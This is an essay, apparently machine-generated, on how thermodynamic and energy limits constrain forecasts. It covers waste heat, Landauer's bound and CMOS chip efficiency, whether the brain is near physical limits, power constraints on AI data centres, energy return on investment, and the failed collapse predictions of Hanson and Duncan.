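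Because of waste heat, energy use on Earth can't grow by 2.3 per cent a year until 2500, so any forecast that requires such growth is wrong. But this limit places almost no constraint on forecasts for the 2020s. Today's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over the globe, roughly a sixtieth of the warming effect of the added carbon dioxide. Climate change from burning fuel could restrict energy use long before waste heat does.

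### From energy to the economy

Murphy took up economic growth in a second post, which the website Resilience republished as *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011). The limit on heat doesn't show that the economy must level off when energy use does, because economists measure output by what people will pay, which isn't a physical quantity. For example, readers can value a good novel more than a bad one even if both use the same amount of paper. The United States used about as much energy in 2024 as in 2000, although its economy grew by well over half. Part of the explanation is that it now imports more goods from factories abroad.

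Murphy's best argument is about prices. If the economy kept growing while the energy supply stayed fixed, energy's share of spending would keep shrinking until one person could afford to buy the whole supply and bring everything else to a halt. He concluded that this share can't fall below some floor, so output must stop growing too.

But a floor under energy's share of spending doesn't stop growth. Say energy accounts for a tenth of all spending. If output doubles and the energy supply doesn't, the price of energy can double relative to other things, and energy will still account for a tenth. What would have to keep rising is the value that people get from each joule. For output to grow by 2 per cent a year for 400 years on a fixed energy supply, that value would have to rise about 2,750-fold. It may be impossible to find that many improvements, since people will always need food and warmth,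 but no law of thermodynamics gives the maximum. (Garrett's fixed ratio of wealth to energy, which *Will growth transition to collapse?* puts at 7.1 watts per thousand dollars, would supply one if it were a law.)

The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, described Murphy as trying to show that every alternative energy source will fail and that growth will soon stop or reverse. The waste-heat calculation can't show that this will happen soon, because that depends on what solar panels, batteries and reactors cost over the next few decades.

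### The least energy a computation can use

Computing has a bound of its own. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one. By Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, so its surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least:

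kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature

In 2012 physicists in Lyon tested Landauer's limit with a tiny glass bead that a laser could hold in either of two positions. The more slowly they erased the bit stored in the bead's position, the closer the average heat released came to the limit.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses about 7×10⁻¹³ joules for one operation on 16-bit numbers. That is about 240 million times Landauer's bound, but this ratio overstates the room for improvement because a single operation involves many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, made a more realistic estimate for CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all present chips. They calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each operation it completes in a clock cycle. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors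 switch in a cycle, so each operation involves about 15,000 switches.

A switch also has to be reliable. If the energy holding a bit in place were close to kT, random thermal motion would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues estimate the minimum energy for a reliable switch at between 3×10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7×10⁻¹³ | 240 million |
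| One switch on an H100, including its share of the wiring | 5×10⁻¹⁷ | 17,000 |
| One reliable switch at the limit | 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 to 350 |
| Erasing one bit | 2.9×10⁻²¹ | 1 |

The wiring matters because charging the wires between transistors probably now takes more energy than the transistors themselves. Ho and colleagues wrote the energy of one operation as:

E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

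Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. C is the wires' capacitance per metre (the charge each metre stores per volt), L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers, and drew values at random from the ranges many times. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7×10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, which put the limit at about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way.

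Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about 2.25×10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts. That is about 60 per cent more per joule than the H100, which leaves room for a 130-fold improvement before chips reach the limit. For 4-bit numbers the remaining factor is about 520, because the B200 does 4-bit operations only four times as fast as 16-bit ones, rather than 16 times. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips. At that rate, chips would reach the limit between about 2043 and 2048.

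Even then, the limit would apply to only one technology. Ho and colleagues left out reversible computing, in which circuits recover most of the energy stored in them and avoid erasing bits. In principle, reversible circuits can use less energy than Landauer's limit, though nobody has made them practical for large processors. Cooling a chip doesn't avoid Landauer's limit, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

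The estimate can still rule out some extrapolations. Cotra's evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains in history. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that size in about 20 years. On CMOS chips at the estimated limit of efficiency, using 4-bit numbers, 10⁴¹ operations would take about 2×10²⁵ joules, some 35,000 times the energy the world now uses in a year. No growth in investment could make such a run possible on conventional chips by the 2040s, so the extrapolation must fail before it reaches 10⁴¹ operations.

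### Is the brain close to its limits?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, each one uses about 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules, or seven million times Landauer's bound. Yudkowsky similarly estimated in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. If he is right, AI systems could eventually think using far less energy than people do.

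In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell distinguished several kinds of efficiency, including energy, space, speed and the use of data, and argued that the brain does about as well as physics allows on several of them. If he is right, a machine that had only just matched the brain would already have used up most of the possible gains in hardware. Forecasts of rapid self-improvement then couldn't assume that it would become vastly more capable overnight by redesigning its chips.

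Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what counts as one operation. In Cannell's view, a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, multiplies signals of varying strength, which takes far more energy than flipping a bit. This view has some basis in physics. If molecules arrive at random and about N are expected, the count typically varies by √N, so telling 256 levels of signal apart takes about 65,000 molecules. But 16 levels would take only about 250, so the minimum depends heavily on how precise a synapse has to be, which we can't work out from thermodynamics.

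Cannell also argued that moving signals uses most of the energy in any case. This is true of brains and present chips, but no physical law requires it. Light in a good optical fibre travels about 15 kilometres before half of it is lost. Converting signals to light and back uses energy, so fibre may be no use over the distances inside a chip, but that is an engineering problem. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replied that Cannell's energy analysis was flawed. Others asked why a brain at the limit would need to pump thousands of ions and molecules in and out of cells to send one signal.

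In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a reward for checking Cannell's post, which had impressed him but which he couldn't judge himself. He left open whether Cannell's conclusions about AI would follow even if the physics were right. I think this is the most important point in the dispute, because a limit on efficiency doesn't limit how powerful AI can become. Suppose an AI system as capable as a person needed 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain. The electricity that data centres used in 2025 would still run nearly three million such systems. Better algorithms could also get more out of the same number of operations, as they have every year so far. If Cannell is right, he has ruled out only one route to very fast improvement.

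### What holds AI back now

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, for AI and all their other work, such as video streaming and banking. The heat from that electricity equals about half a millionth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Data centres' electricity use would have to grow 20,000-fold for the heat to reach 1 per cent of that sunlight.

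Developers complain about much more ordinary constraints. A new data centre needs processors, memory, a building and a grid connection, and whichever is scarcest limits its size. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Grid connections can also take years, and the grid operator stopped taking applications from new data centres around Dublin. Some developers have avoided the wait by installing their own gas turbines, but so many have done this that turbine makers now have orders for years ahead, which makes turbines a constraint too.

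Until recently, electricity was a minor expense for AI data centres. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 for five years would cost about $3,000, against $30,000 for the chip. But a cheap input can limit computation if nobody can get more of it in time. Where power is scarce, a chip that does twice as much computation per joule doubles how much a data centre can do.

A rough calculation shows that power will limit AI long before Landauer's bound does. The computing used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, while chip efficiency has grown about 1.3-fold. If training runs don't get longer, their power has to grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would go from using 200 megawatts to needing all the world's electricity, about 3.5 terawatts, within eight years. Longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic can delay this,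 but the growth in computing will have to slow well before chips reach the limits of CMOS. When it slows will depend on how fast companies can build power stations and how much they are willing to pay.

### Net energy

It takes energy to get energy. Oil companies have to drill wells and pump the oil, and solar firms have to melt silicon. Researchers describe this with a ratio called energy return on investment, or EROI, which is the energy gained for each unit invested. A source with an EROI of 20 yields 20 units for every one spent, so 19 are left for other uses. In general:

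usable share = (EROI − 1) / EROI = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Usable share | Total output needed to supply 100 usable units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1 | 0% | Impossible |

When the energy returned per unit of energy invested falls from 20 to 5, the share of energy output left for society drops by only 15 percentage points, but a further fall from 5 to 2 lowers it by another 30. A country could therefore use up its best oil fields for decades with little sign of trouble and then get into difficulty quite quickly.

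This accounting is sound, and the last row of the table is a true bound, because a society can't live on sources that return less energy than they take. (A single process can be worthwhile even if it loses energy, because the form of energy matters. A power station burns two or three units of coal to make one unit of electricity, and a computer can't run on coal.) But the formula doesn't include time. To predict when a society would reach that limit, a forecaster needs to know how fast EROI is falling for each source and what people will use instead.

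### Hanson's ten years

In August 1999 Jay Hanson, who ran the website dieoff.org, told an academic mailing list that "immutable energy laws" showed that "our society will end forever in less than ten years". The physicist Nuno Barradas quoted the claim in *Joule and Carnot are either laughing or turning in their graves* (1999) and pointed out that the Sun constantly supplies the Earth with high-quality energy, and that the main reason people didn't use more of it was that oil was cheaper. He was wrong, though, to say that the laws of thermodynamics don't apply to the Earth, since they also cover systems that exchange energy with their surroundings.

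Hanson replied the next day in *Energy or Minerals?* (1999) with the net-energy argument that miners take the richest and most accessible deposits first, so each further tonne of fuel tends to take more energy to extract. A day later, in *Offer Reiterated* (1999), he predicted that present forms of government would not survive the next 50 years and that people would largely abandon cities such as Phoenix. The end of society and the end of present governments are different events, but he had cited the same laws for both, and those laws don't determine a timescale of either ten years or fifty.

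The ten-year figure came from a forecast about oil. Hanson (1999), in *HOT HOT HOT*, expected world production to peak around 2005 and cited studies showing that nothing could replace conventional oil. He was nearly right about the peak in conventional crude, which leveled off at about that time. In 2010 the International Energy Agency said that it had probably peaked in 2006. But total oil production kept growing, largely because American companies learned to extract oil from shale, and the world also burned more coal and gas.

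Society had not ended by August 2009, when Hanson's ten years were up. In January of that year, Resilience's *Reality Report* (2009) had credited his website with "uncanny accuracy" about key trends. The praise was understandable, because oil had reached a record price the summer before and the banking system had nearly collapsed.

Hanson's site later called increasing net energy as people had in the past "physically impossible (thermodynamics)". Bountiful Energy's *Thermodynamics does not imply near-term energy descent* (2011) replied that this would follow only if the Earth were isolated, nobody could turn matter into energy and fossil fuels were the only source. None of these conditions holds, and even if all of them did, thermodynamics wouldn't give the year when growth had to stop, which would depend on how much fuel was left and how fast people burned it.

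### The road to Olduvai

To his credit, Richard Duncan, an electrical engineer, made a more precise forecast that anyone can check. He named his theory after Olduvai Gorge, a Stone Age site in Tanzania, because he thought people would soon be living in something like the Stone Age again. In *World Energy Production, Population Growth, and the Road to the Olduvai Gorge*, Duncan (2001) measured civilisation by energy use per person, in barrels of oil equivalent a year. This figure peaked at 11.15 barrels in 1979. He defined industrial civilisation as the period when the figure is above about 30 per cent of its peak. By that definition, it began in 1930, at 3.32 barrels, and he predicted that it would end by 2030.

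Duncan postulated that the world is a closed system and that it tends towards equilibrium. The first postulate is nearly correct, because he used "closed" in its strict sense. The second doesn't determine the level at which energy use will settle. The geophysicist M. King Hubbert, whom Duncan claimed as a forerunner, had written in 1949 that sunlight could physically sustain a high level of energy use indefinitely.

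Duncan took his dates from the shape of a curve. He predicted that energy use per person would fall by 0.67 per cent a year from 2000 to 2012, then by 5.44 per cent a year until 2030 as permanent blackouts spread across the world. He had worked on power networks and knew how fragile they can be. But blackouts usually end when engineers repair the grid, and he had no measurement showing that repairs would stop in 2012.

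He revised the theory several times.

| Version | What energy use per person had done since 1979 | When the steep fall would start | End of industrial civilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Fallen by 0.33% a year | 2012 | 2030 |
| 2005 | Stayed level | About 2008 | About 2030 |
| 2009 | Fallen by 1.9% in total by 2000, then risen by 9.7% by 2007 | After a new peak in 2010 | 2030 |

In *The Olduvai Theory*, Duncan (2005) also predicted that the world's population would peak at 6.9 billion in 2015 and fall to 2 billion by 2050. The population was about 7.4 billion in 2015 and is 8.3 billion now. He doubted that governments and companies could raise the 15 trillion dollars the energy system would need by 2030. By 2025 they were investing about 3 trillion dollars a year in energy.

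The rise in world energy use per person after 2000 should have been the most damaging evidence against Duncan's theory, since he had forecast a fall. In *The Olduvai Theory*, Duncan (2009) attributed the rise to just a few countries, mainly China, India and Brazil, and he moved the peak but kept the end date. But those countries had well over a third of the world's people, so a forecast of world energy use most needed to get their growth right.

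The rates in Duncan's 2001 paper imply that people would use energy equivalent to about 4.6 barrels of oil each in 2025. The Energy Institute's figure of about 600 exajoules works out at about 12.7 barrels each, more than in 1979. Statisticians have changed how they count some energy sources since Duncan wrote, but fossil fuels alone came to nearly 11 barrels. Energy use per person would now have to fall by almost a quarter every year until 2030 for his theory to come true on time. Total energy demand fell by only about 4 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic.
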